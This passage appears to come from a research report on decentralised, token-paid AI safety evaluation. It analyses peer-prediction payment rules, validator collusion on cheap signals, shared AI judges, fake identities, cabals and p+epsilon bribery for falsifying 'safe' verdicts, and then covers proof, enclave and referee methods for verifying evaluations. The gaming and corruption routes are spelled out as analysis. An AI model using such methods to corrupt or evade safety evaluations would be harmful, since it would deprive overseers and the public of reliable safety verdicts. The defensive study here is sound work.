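The subtraction also rewards validators for reporting problems that most others won't report. When a validator finds an output unsafe, the chance that its partner will call it unsafe rises from 26% to 38%. Reporting "unsafe" then earns 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 on average, while reporting "safe" earns 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12. If validators were paid only for agreeing, "safe" would earn 0.62 and "unsafe" only 0.38, so even a validator that had checked the output would have a reason to hide the failure. Yuma Consensus is closer to paying only for agreement, because it subtracts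 nothing for agreement that would occur by chance. A subnet could still use the multi-task rule by having miners judge the outputs and validators calculate the miners' pay.

For validators with accuracy $p$ and a share $u$ of unsafe outputs, honesty earns

$$2(2p-1)^2\,u(1-u).$$

When the share of unsafe outputs falls from 10% to 1%, an honest validator's average reward falls from 0.065 to 0.007. If judging an output costs 10 tokens, a reward of 1 must be worth more than 154 tokens to cover that cost in the first case and about 1,400 in the second. At 1,400 tokens, an honest validator would win 1,400 on 22.2% of the outputs and lose 1,400 on 21.5%, so its average gain would barely cover the cost of judging. It might have to judge thousands of outputs before the benefit of careful work could be distinguished from luck. The incentive is weakest where failures are rare, as in a well-protected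 model. A subnet could strengthen it by selecting outputs that are more likely to be unsafe. If half of them were, an honest validator's average reward would be 0.18.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium if every validator can do better than chance. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more if validators can't tell the items apart before examining them. Validators would earn the same if they all did the work and then reported the opposite of what they found, but this seems unlikely in practice.

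Random guessing by everyone is also an equilibrium, although it pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a few trusted raters can remove it, even if the software can't identify them. But the incentive to stop guessing is weak. Suppose a validator's partner is a trusted rater 2% of the time, that rater is also right 80% of the time, and everyone else guesses. Careful work then earns 0.02 × 0.065 = 0.0013 payment units per output, so the unit must exceed about 7,700 tokens to cover a cost of 10 tokens.

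### Questions with more than two answers

Validators often grade how serious a failure is instead of answering yes or no. On a scale from 1 to 5, a validator that gives a 4 may expect its partner to give more 3s and 5s than usual, as well as more 4s. If a rule pays only for exact matches, both then have an incentive to merge grades, for instance by reporting every 4 as a 5.

Paying graders for exact matches is safe if, when one grader settles on a grade, a partner is less likely than usual to give any different grade. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) tested this condition on 325,523 grades that students had given each other in 17 online courses. It held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

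Their correlated agreement rule counts two grades as a match if they occur together more often than chance would produce. For grades $i$ and $j$, it calculates

$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)\,P(j)$$

and treats the pair as a match if the result is positive. It then pays for a match on the shared item and subtracts any match across different items, as before. The designer needs to know only which pairs are positive, and software can estimate that from the reports if there are enough items. The number it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of grades.

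Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies earns more than honesty under this rule, and that any strategy that ignores the evidence earns less. Validators may earn just as much by merging two grades that the rule doesn't distinguish.

### What the theorems guarantee

| Rule | Is honesty an equilibrium? | Does it pay best? | What if validators coordinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Yes, if the designer knows the probabilities | Not necessarily | Honesty holds up only against groups below a certain size |
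| Bayesian truth serum | Yes, with very many participants | Yes, with very many participants | No guarantee |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Yes, for yes-or-no questions | Yes, tied with everyone reporting the opposite | The model assumes that they don't |
| Shnayder and colleagues | Yes | Yes, sometimes tied with other strategies that use the evidence | They gain nothing if each relies only on its own tests |

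In an equilibrium, no one gains by changing strategy alone, but several people may still gain by changing together. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), the source of the group-size result in the table, calculates how large a group honest reporting can withstand and proves that it fails above that size. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that validators don't know who their partners are and therefore can't collude. Shnayder and colleagues allow two partners to plan their strategies together in advance, but each must base its reports on its own findings. If one partner does the tests and sends the other its results, the theorem no longer applies. These analyses also leave out outside interests, such as a bribe from the developer of the model under test.

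### The cheap-signal objection

Validators can also coordinate on something unrelated to safety. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, use the example of students who grade each other's essays. Every grader can see an essay's length or formatting at a glance, so graders can coordinate on those features. An AI system's reply also has a length, a first word and probably an identification number, which validators could use in the same way.

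Suppose two validators call an output unsafe whenever its identification number is odd. They always agree on a shared output, and their reports on different outputs match half the time. The multi-task rule pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per output, nearly eight times what honest validators earn in the example with 10% unsafe outputs, and they spend nothing on testing. They could even imitate how often honest validators report outputs as unsafe, by using the numbers to label 26% of outputs unsafe, and still earn 0.385 per output.

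A few trusted raters don't solve this problem. If 2% of partners are trusted and everyone else follows the identification numbers, a validator that switches to honest work gains 0.0013 from the trusted partners and gives up 0.49 from the others. The theorem that removes random guessing doesn't apply because it assumes lazy validators guess independently.

Gao and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects every rule that uses only the participants' reports, needs no advance knowledge of the probabilities and works for any group of three or more. For each such rule, there are circumstances in which honesty isn't the best-paid equilibrium. If testing takes effort or money, there are also circumstances in which everyone would earn more by reporting a signal that is easier to get. Because the rule uses only the reports, it can detect that they are correlated, but not whether the correlation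 comes from safety or from identification numbers.

The theorems don't show that people will coordinate on the signal that takes the least effort, and experiments have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes the first experimental test, from 2014. Online workers who could see what each combination of reports would earn soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while workers with no incentive to be truthful were more honest. The workers played many rounds, which gave them time to learn, and telling the truth took no effort. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of these offered many possible answers, which makes coordination harder. Validators on a token-paid network are more like the workers who coordinated, since they play every round for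 money and could adopt a shared convention by installing the same software.

### Checking a few reports against ground truth

Gao and colleagues propose a simpler scheme. A trusted evaluator examines a random share of the items, and participants earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator on those items. On all other items they receive a fixed amount, regardless of what anyone reported. Planted tests use the same principle, but someone must prepare the answers beforehand.

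Suppose the payment unit is 1,000 tokens, judging an output costs 10 tokens, and 10% of outputs are unsafe. The trusted evaluator and the validators are each right 80% of the time, and the multi-task formula compares a validator's reports with the trusted ones. Honest work earns an average of 65 tokens for each report the trusted evaluator checks, while basing reports on identification numbers earns nothing. Honest work is therefore worthwhile if the trusted evaluator checks more than 15% of the reports.

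Suppose the network replaces the fixed amount with peer prediction, so each unchecked report earns the multi-task payment against another validator's reports. Validators who follow the identification numbers get 500 tokens for each unchecked report. The trusted evaluator would have to check at least 89% of the reports to make honesty better for the group. With a payment unit of 10,000 tokens, the 15% falls to 1.5%, but the 89% falls only to 87%.

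Gao and colleagues show that adding peer prediction does not reduce the checking needed under any rule of this general kind that they know of, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues. With peer prediction, the checks have to outweigh what the whole group earns by staying lazy together, whereas a validator who receives a fixed payment can decide whether to work without considering what the others do. A grading system with such checks had also worked well over three years in a large class.

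Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort", but did not publish the calculation behind that view. Part of the disagreement is about what rewards cost. Gao and colleagues try to minimize checks and treat rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades or points. A token-paid network can also create its own rewards, but its tokens have a market price, so very large payment units are a real expense. The scheme also needs an evaluator whose judgments are unbiased, even if sometimes wrong, and people may not agree on who that is for a borderline reply.

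### Replies to the objection

Shnayder and colleagues accept that unintended signals are a pervasive problem. Their rule withstands them provided that honest findings produce more correlation beyond chance than any other signal validators could use. On yes-or-no questions, however, honest validators can never earn more than validators who report a feature that everyone can see and that splits the items in half, because reporting that feature earns 0.5, the most the rule can pay. Honest validators could equal that only if they never made a mistake and exactly half of the outputs were unsafe, and they would still have the cost of testing. With 10% unsafe outputs, even perfect validators earn only 0.18.

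Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, try to remove the reward for signals that take little effort to obtain. They assume that people who work hard can predict what lazy people would report. A careful grader, for example, can guess what grade an essay would get from someone who had only skimmed it. Their rules therefore let participants report the low-effort answer alongside their own. As *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) explains, the rules then pay for the information that a high-effort signal adds to the lower-effort ones.

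This could work against obvious shortcuts, such as marking long replies as harmful. It is less promising against validators who conspire, because they could hash each identification number with a secret password and let the result determine their reports. An honest validator without the password couldn't predict those reports, so the assumption would fail.

*Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2019) keeps the earlier version's finding that the simpler scheme gives stronger guarantees with less checking.

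### Validators that use the same AI judge

Validators may send all outputs to an AI model and submit its verdicts. Even without coordinating, many could choose the same popular or cheap model, and then their mistakes would no longer be independent. Miller and colleagues assume that raters' impressions are independent of one another given the true quality, and Dasgupta and Ghosh make the same assumption about raters' mistakes in their calculation.

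Suppose two validators use the same AI judge, which is right 80% of the time and always gives the same verdict on the same output. As before, 10% of outputs are unsafe. The validators' reports are identical, including the mistakes, so the multi-task rule pays them 1 − 0.615 = 0.385 per output, about six times what equally accurate but independent validators earn.

If one of them stopped using the AI judge and evaluated every output perfectly, its reports would match its partner's 80% of the time. Reports on different outputs would match 69% of the time by chance. Its reward would fall from 0.385 to 0.108, even though all its reports were correct.

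Shnayder and colleagues' theorem still holds in this case, because it allows any correlation between partners' findings on the same item. But an "honest" report is then a faithful copy of the AI judge's verdict, so if the judge consistently misses a certain kind of attack, the validators earn the most by missing it too.

Asking people to review the AI judge's verdicts may not restore independence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective questions. Those who saw an AI model's suggestions often adopted them, and they felt more confident but worked no faster. When the researchers graded AI models against these labels, some F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were as much as 0.56 higher than with labels from people who saw no suggestions.

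Researchers are now adapting peer prediction to such conditions. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) applies it to crowd workers who pass off AI-generated answers as their own, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models. A network could also require its validators to use different AI judges, but this would help only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

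Comparing validators with ground truth restores the incentive to judge accurately rather than copy the AI judge. Against a trusted evaluator who is always right, the multi-task formula gives a perfect validator 0.18 per output and a validator that copies the AI judge 0.108.

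## Theory: fake identities, collusion and bribery

Most results on peer prediction assume that validators are separate people who make no deals with each other. On an open network, one person can run several validators, and validators can agree privately on what to report.

### Why an open network can't count people

A common protection against faulty or dishonest computers is to give several of them the same task and compare the results. This fails if one person secretly runs them all. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a network can't rule this out without a trusted authority to certify identities, except under conditions that no large network meets.

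In Douceur's model, a computer knows strangers only through their messages. Two strangers can prove to it directly that they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with 64 times the computing power of the weakest participant can therefore pass as 64 participants. If the network tests newcomers one at a time, the attacker can reuse its hardware for each test and create any number of identities.

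Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent fake identities, because an attacker who controls enough accepted identities to satisfy the vouching rule can vouch for as many more as they want. For the tests to work, all participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else simultaneously, and the number of participants required to vouch for a newcomer would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants. The alternative is a central authority that gives each person one certificate. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this requires a manual or in-person check in practice, which would end anonymous participation.

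### What stake-weighting fixes and what it leaves

Because anyone can create many identities, open networks generally weight participants by a scarce resource, such as computing power or locked-up cryptocurrency (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024, *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*). Splitting that resource among many identities then gains no extra votes, but it still hides who controls them, so readers can't tell how many of the evaluations are independent.

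Suppose nine validators with equal stakes judge whether a model is safe, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If they work independently, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. If one person runs five of them and submits the same judgment through each, the majority is wrong whenever that person is, or 20% of the time, although the public record shows nine names in both cases.

People who run such networks describe hidden control as common. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Decentralization*, collected 35 survey responses, some partial, and interviewed seven operators of blockchain validators, mostly from the Cosmos group of networks. Many of the networks they discussed had a central authority in practice, often a foundation that lent its tokens to validators of its choice. The sample is small and the operators volunteered, so the study doesn't show how widespread the problem is.

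Stake-weighting doesn't limit miners' use of fake identities, because their pay depends on their scores rather than their stake. If ten miners do equally good work, each receives 10% of the miners' pay. If one of them registers nine more times and submits reworded versions of its answer, it holds 10 of 19 registrations and receives 53%. This is profitable whenever the extra income exceeds the cost of the extra registrations.

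Such duplicates also distort safety test results, since one weakness reported in 50 wordings can look like 50 weaknesses. A subnet can pay only the first miner who reports each weakness, but validators then have to judge whether two prompts exploit the same one.

### Validators that own miners

A validator can also own some of the miners it scores. Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2021) introduced the network in the paper *BitTensor*, where they call a group whose members falsely rate one another a "cabal". They acknowledge that nobody can audit the scores, so the basic payment rule rewards a cabal's false ratings the same way as any others.

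Yuma Consensus makes it unprofitable for a small validator to use its own stake to favor a miner it owns. Suppose two miners do equally good work and honest validators score them (0.5, 0.5). A validator with 20% of the stake owns the second miner and submits (0, 1). Even after clipping, its miner's share of the miners' pay rises from 50% to 55.6%, but its own share of the validators' pay falls from 20% to 11.1%. If miners and validators receive equal totals, the owner loses more than it gains. With 55% of the stake, however, the same strategy would earn the owner all of the miners' pay and 71% of the validators' pay.

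Cheating can become profitable if the stake belongs to delegators. A validator that keeps 18% of the dividends and passes on the rest bears only 1.6 points of that 8.9-point loss, while its miner gains 5.6 points. The profit lasts until the delegators notice their lower returns and leave.

Clipping also doesn't protect against leaked test items. If all validators draw items from a shared pool, a dishonest validator can give its miner the answers. Honest validators will then score that miner highly too.

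Networks can look for suspicious voting patterns. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network whose participants answer questions and rank one another's answers. For each pair, the software tracks how often one participant ranks the other in the top half. If the rate is more than 1.2 times what chance would produce, the software reduces the weight it applies to that pair. With 100 participants, the threshold is about 61%. At the lower end of the typical penalty, two colluders who always rank each other in the top half would lose about 98% of that weight, but two who do so 60% of the time would lose nothing. As written, the formula would also penalize an honest participant for consistently ranking the best participant highly.

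### The honest-majority assumption

Rao and colleagues argue that a cabal with a minority of the stake should shrink over time. Their formula multiplies each group's stake by a trust factor,

$$T(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(x-0.5)}},$$

where $x$ is the group's share of all stake. In their simulation, each round creates new stake equal to 10% of the total and divides it in proportion to stake times trust. A cabal that starts with 49% has about 0.01% after 100 rounds.

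However, the formula is the same for both groups, so if the cabal started with 51% of the stake, the honest group would shrink to 0.01% instead. The simulation also assumes that the cabal never buys stake. After the first round, the cabal still has 48.8%, so buying another 1.3% of all stake from the honest group would give it the majority, and the trust factor would then work in its favor.

Bittensor has replaced this formula with Yuma Consensus, but that also needs an honest majority. In most subnets that Lui and Sun studied, a few wallets could have outvoted everyone else.

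### A bribe that costs nothing

An attacker can bribe a majority instead of owning one. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, the lead founder of Ethereum, describes an especially cheap way to do this, which he credits to Andrew Miller.

Suppose a model is unsafe and validators vote on whether it is safe. Each earns $P$ tokens for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises to pay everyone who votes "safe" $P+\varepsilon$ tokens, slightly more than the normal reward, but only if the majority votes "unsafe". If "safe" wins, the attacker owes nothing.

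| A validator's vote | Most others vote "unsafe" | Most others vote "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | $P$ | 0 |
| "Safe", without the bribe | 0 | $P$ |
| "Safe", with the bribe | $P+\varepsilon$ | $P$ |

The bribe means that a validator earns more by voting "safe", however the others vote. If all validators do so, "safe" wins, the network pays them their normal reward, and the attacker pays nothing. The attack works even if every validator expects it to fail, because the attacker has promised to compensate those who vote "safe" if they end up in the minority.

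The attacker does need capital, because validators have to believe the promise. With 101 validators, a reward of 10 tokens and a bribe of 11, the most it could owe is 550 tokens, if 50 validators voted "safe" and narrowly lost. It could lock that amount in a blockchain program that pays out automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working, openly published programs of this kind for bribing Ethereum's validators, though they target the running of the blockchain, not evaluations.

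Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining has a similar weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough participants are honest to make attackers doubt they would succeed. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the basic voting scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery, for instance because someone who would lose from a false verdict could offer a counter-bribe. But the people an unsafe model would harm are usually too scattered to organize one.

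### Would validators protect the value of their tokens?

Validators can have reason to accept a bribe even if their tokens could become worthless once the bribed verdict came to light. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) shows this with a model in which a successful attack destroys the token's value. If the attack succeeds, a validator that refused the bribe loses the value of its stake along with everyone else, while one that accepted at least has the bribe. If the attack fails, the token keeps its value, and a validator that accepted needs only slightly more than its normal reward to come out ahead. Accepting is better in both cases, so the attacker's cost in this model is close to zero.

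This reasoning applies only to validators too small to affect the outcome. A validator with 40% of the stake knows that its vote may decide whether the token collapses, so it would want compensation for that loss. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) finds that spreading power among many small participants can make bribery cheaper. But *DAO Decentralization* (2023), a study of organizations that govern themselves by token votes, stresses that concentrated holdings let a briber deal with a few large players. These findings are compatible because large holders may demand more money but are easier to approach discreetly, and an attacker can choose whichever route costs less.

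Confiscating the stake of guilty validators would punish them individually. Budish and colleagues prove that this can work for blockchains if messages arrive within a known time and the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake. It requires proof of guilt, such as two contradictory messages signed by the same validator, and the proof must arrive before the attacker can sell its tokens. A false safety score doesn't provide such proof. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) gives the example of a vote in which 80% report one answer and 20% another. The protocol is "precisely symmetrical" between truth and lies, so the software can't determine whether the 20% are attackers or the only honest voters left.

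### Defenses and their limits

Larger deposits raise the amount an attacker has to promise. Paul Sztorc, who designed an early betting system of this kind, proposed that minority voters lose part of their deposits, with larger losses in closer votes. The bribe then has to cover a deposit instead of one round's reward. The bribe still costs the attacker nothing if the attack succeeds. An honest validator that finds a real danger also loses its deposit if the others miss it.

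Appeals give honest participants time to respond. *Augur* (2015) describes a betting platform whose token holders can dispute a reported result for seven days by staking tokens on a different one. If the first report has 100 tokens behind it, overturning it takes 200, reversing that takes 300, and the next two disputes take 600 and 1,200. Those who back the final result earn a 50% return on successful disputes. But appeals only work if someone knows the truth and can raise the money to dispute a false result. An attacker can also target the final vote. If participants expect that vote to be bribed, they have reason to support the false answer from the start.

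Secret ballots stop voters from following a large token holder who votes early, a concern raised by a disputed March 2025 vote among UMA token holders. Commit-reveal voting doesn't prevent bribery, because it eventually reveals every vote and lets the briber check who earned a payment. Permanently secret votes would make checking harder, but a validator could still hand its voting keys to the briber.

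*SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of decentralized betting markets, also recommends drawing voters at random and using larger panels on appeal. An attacker with 20% of the stake has about a 6% chance of controlling a majority of a five-member panel, and about a 0.4% chance with a 15-member panel. But a small panel is cheap to bribe once its members are known, and an attacker can promise in advance to pay whoever is drawn. A developer that could resubmit its model freely could keep doing so until it got a favorable panel.

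The last resort is a fork, in which the network splits into two versions, one for each answer, and people choose which to use. On Augur, a fork begins when a successful dispute involves at least 2.5% of all tokens. It can take 60 days, during which no other bet can settle. In theory, users will abandon the version built on a lie, leaving its tokens worthless. This may work for an election result that everyone can look up. But users who can't tell whether a model is safe won't know which version to abandon, and the developer may have released the model long before the fork ends.

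*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (Williams and Peterson, 2019) argues that rewarding voters for agreeing with each other is unlikely to work once participants can make binding deals. Its design instead lets customers decide afterward who told the truth, and excludes the liars from future fees. The proof covers only common knowledge, roughly what anyone with internet access can quickly verify. A reproducible model failure could qualify if everyone had access to the model, but the absence of dangerous abilities could not.

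### The cost of corrupting a verdict

If validators can't be assumed honest, security depends on money. A result has economic security if corrupting it costs more than the corruption would earn:

$$C>\Pi_{\text{inside}}+\Pi_{\text{outside}}.$$

Here $C$ is the least an attacker would have to spend or lose, $\Pi_{\text{inside}}$ is its profit within the network, such as extra tokens for its miners, and $\Pi_{\text{outside}}$ is any other value the attacker gets from the false result.

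The market value of a subnet's tokens gives a first estimate of $C$. In March 2026, Maymin put the combined value of the 128 subnets' tokens at about $1.4 billion, or $11 million each on average, with TAO at about $345. By December 8, TAO had fallen to $153, according to EconoTimes' *Bittensor (TAO) Near $153 as Price Stays Below Four Moving Averages* (2026). If the subnets' tokens had kept their March prices in TAO and their supply hadn't changed, they would have been worth about $620 million in total, or $4.9 million per subnet. Both assumptions are rough, and individual subnets can be far from the average.

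Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion a year after costs, or $2.7 million a day. A false "safe" verdict that prevented a two-day delay would be worth more than all the tokens of an average subnet at the December estimate. At the March value, it would have to prevent a delay of just over four days. These earnings are hypothetical, but the break-even point is so low that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. However, corrupting the verdict is only worth something if customers or regulators care what the subnet reports.

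### Why market value is a poor guide

An attack may cost far less than a subnet's market value. The attacker needs only enough tokens for a majority of the votes, and can sell them afterward because Yuma Consensus doesn't confiscate stake. The net cost is then the fall in the tokens' price plus trading costs. The attacker could even profit from that fall by betting against the token.

Bribing validators could be even cheaper. At the December price, the network issued about $550,000 worth of TAO a day, or $4,300 per subnet on average. If participants' pay is worth about the same and validators receive 41%, an average subnet's validators together earn about $1,800 a day, or $90 per payment round. On default settings, one round of false scores costs a validator at most about one round's dividends, so an attacker using the p+epsilon method would have to promise little more than that. A top-eight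 subnet may pay about eight times the average, which is still a small sum for a large developer.

Buying tokens can also cost more than their market value suggests, because the trading pools are small. A pool keeps the product of its two token reserves constant, so the price rises as someone buys. If a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 100,000 subnet tokens, 50,000 tokens would cost 500 TAO at the listed price of 0.01 TAO, but the purchase would actually take 1,000 TAO. Buying 90,000 tokens would cost 9,000 TAO, ten times the listed price. Most of the votes may also belong to people who aren't selling.

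Market value also moves for reasons unrelated to evaluation. TAO fell 10.9% in one day in November 2026, which *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes to a wider retreat from cryptocurrency. Buying control of a subnet became cheaper in dollars that day, although its validators were no less careful. Rahman and colleagues warn that if an attack lowers the price, the next attack becomes cheaper too.

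### Profits that the network can't see

The outside profit is hard to limit because the network doesn't know who relies on its results. *Augur* describes the same problem in betting. The platform can measure the money bet on it, but other sites may settle bets by its results without paying it or telling anyone. *Augur* calls these bets parasitic and admits that their total is unknowable. It assumes that they add up to at most half the amount bet on the platform, that a fifth of all tokens would side with the truth in a fork, and that tokens on the false side would be worthless. Under these assumptions, the tokens must be worth at least 7.5 times the amount bet on the platform.

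A safety verdict can be worth money to the developer, its investors, its insurers and anyone trading its shares. None of them has to hold the subnet's tokens. The most a network can confiscate from a validator is its stake, and that limit doesn't rise when the verdict becomes more valuable. Budish (2025) similarly argues in *Trust at Scale* that trust without government or law is "deeply economically limited" because the cost of maintaining it has to grow in proportion to the value it protects.

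Suppose a false verdict would be worth $500 million. Even if a subnet could prove guilt and confiscate the stake of every dishonest validator, it would need more than $1 billion in total stake for a majority to have that much to lose. If validators expected a 10% annual return, this would cost over $100 million a year, not including the cost of running tests. Deb and colleagues propose selling insurance backed by confiscated stake, which also depends on proving guilt. The amount of coverage people buy would show how much protection they need.

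A developer caught bribing validators could face lawsuits and lose customers, and those losses can grow with the harm. This is a real deterrent, but it depends on courts, the developer's reputation, and someone discovering the bribe and tracing it to the developer.

For low-stakes verdicts, such as a ranking that helps hobbyists choose among free models, token penalties may be enough, since few people would pay to change the result. Reports of failures can support higher-stakes decisions if outsiders can reproduce the failures, because a bribed majority can't make a false report reproducible. The majority could still suppress a true report unless the evidence is public. A "safe" verdict that decides whether a leading model goes on sale needs protection beyond the token vote, such as an identifiable party that repeats the tests and is liable for errors. The stakes can also rise without any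 change to a subnet's rules, because a large buyer or a regulator begins to rely on its scores.

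## Cryptographic proof that an evaluation was run as reported

Much of an evaluation is computation. A program sends prompts to a model, collects the replies and counts the results. Others can check this part without trusting the validator who ran it or voting on the result. If a validator reports that a model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests, the validator could support the report with a mathematical proof or a signature from secure hardware. Alternatively, someone else could repeat the run, and a referee could help settle any disagreement.

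### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a specific model gave a specific reply to a specific prompt, and the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay secret.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for proving evaluation results. The model's owner publishes a hash of the parameters, which commits the owner to a specific model without disclosing it. The owner then runs the test and generates a proof that a model with that hash produced each answer. The owner can also prove that a score was computed from those answers without revealing them. Later, a user who doubts that a reply came from the tested model can challenge the owner to prove it.

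Such proofs rely on random checks of arithmetic. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, $C=AB$. Repeating the multiplication would cost the checker as much as it cost the owner. Instead, the checker can pick a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr,$$

which takes far fewer steps. If any entry in $C$ is wrong, the test fails for almost every choice of $r$. Full proof systems apply related checks to the model's entire calculation, and the checker never needs the parameters. The owner must commit to the calculation before learning the random numbers, so it can't fit an error to them.

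The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters. In February 2025, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues) still estimated that proving a computation took at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it. FlashProve, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them at a time. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). One GPU processes about 110 text tokens (words or word fragments, not cryptocurrency) per second. At that rate, 100 requests of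 1,024 text tokens would take about 16 minutes. Each proof is 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

By default, though, a FlashProve proof covers only one text token of a reply. An optional setting covers all of them to a looser standard. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies from models with about 32 billion parameters, including any random choices and the point where the reply stops. Proving a request of 4,096 text tokens costs 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's parameters. The system therefore suits open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

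Both systems prove that a whole-number version of the model was run, because ordinary GPU arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. The conversion changes the model a little. Solberg reports that the most likely next text token differed from the original model's at 7% to 9% of positions for FlashProve and 14% for one of Sable's models. Two other models in Sable scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, but those tests don't measure whether a converted model still refuses the same requests.

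*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by proving random samples of the original model's computation. On default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the text tokens in every reply and still pass. This is too lax for a safety test, since changing the first few words can turn compliance into a refusal. Lowering the replaceable share to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

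Only someone who has the model's parameters can produce any of these proofs. A validator can do this for an open model, but only the developer or its hosting company can do it for a closed one, so the validator then needs the developer's cooperation and has to show it the prompts.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that the computer's owner can neither read nor alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

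1. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a record of the software inside it. This signed record is called an attestation.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes a second attestation, which ties hashes of the model, program and questions to the result.
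4. Users can later connect to an enclave that loads only the tested model and signs each reply.

Neither side sees the other's secrets, so the developer can't train the model on the questions. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It generated fewer than two text tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 text tokens, 48 times the cost on an unprotected GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, although in 2025 an enclave couldn't yet span several GPUs. Compression lowered the model's score on a knowledge test from 59% to 51%, but the compressed model gave about as many toxic replies as the full version (12 and 13 out of 500).

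An attestation is only as reliable as the company that makes the chip and controls its signing keys. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, quotes NVIDIA as excluding "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what its secure H100 GPU protects against. This matters more on a token-paid network than in a guarded data center, because an anonymous validator may own the machine and have months to attack it. Running the same test on chips from several makers would let readers rely on whichever maker they trust, but a thief could then steal the model or the questions by breaking any one of the chips.

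### Recomputation with a referee

For an open model, a second validator can repeat the test, but if the results differ, it is hard to decide who is right. Verde, developed at the company Gensyn, solves this with a referee that has little computing power. Suppose the second validator counts 94 refusals instead of 97. Both validators submit hashes of their intermediate results, and the referee looks for the first point where the hashes differ. The search might narrow to the 41st reply, then to the 12th text token of that reply, then to one multiplication. The referee redoes only that multiplication and rejects the result of whoever got it wrong. Truebit settles disputes about ordinary programs in the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

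Honest validators have to get the same result down to the last digit. Computers round after every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. Gensyn's software makes every GPU use the same order. This added about 60% to the cost of running a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Two such runs cost about 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run, far less than a cryptographic proof would cost.

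Verde guarantees a correct result if at least one of the two validators is honest. If one person runs both under different names, they can agree on a false result, leaving no dispute for the referee to settle. Both validators must also submit their hashes under seal, so that the second can't copy the first's instead of doing the work. Both need the model's parameters, which rules out closed models unless the developer shares them.

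*TOPLOC* describes a looser check that doesn't require identical results. The provider submits a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, and a checker with the same model tests whether the fingerprint fits. In experiments, the check detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

### The report of 97 refusals

| Part of the claim | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware | Referee |
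|---|---|---|---|
| This model answered | Yes, in its whole-number version | Yes, if the model fits in the enclave | Yes, for models that both validators hold |
| These were the prompts | Yes | Yes, and they can stay secret | Yes, but both validators see them |
| This AI judge graded the replies | Yes, with a second set of proofs | Yes, if the judge runs in the enclave | Yes, if both can run the judge |
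| A person graded the replies carefully | No | No | No |
| The validator left out no other runs | No | No | No |

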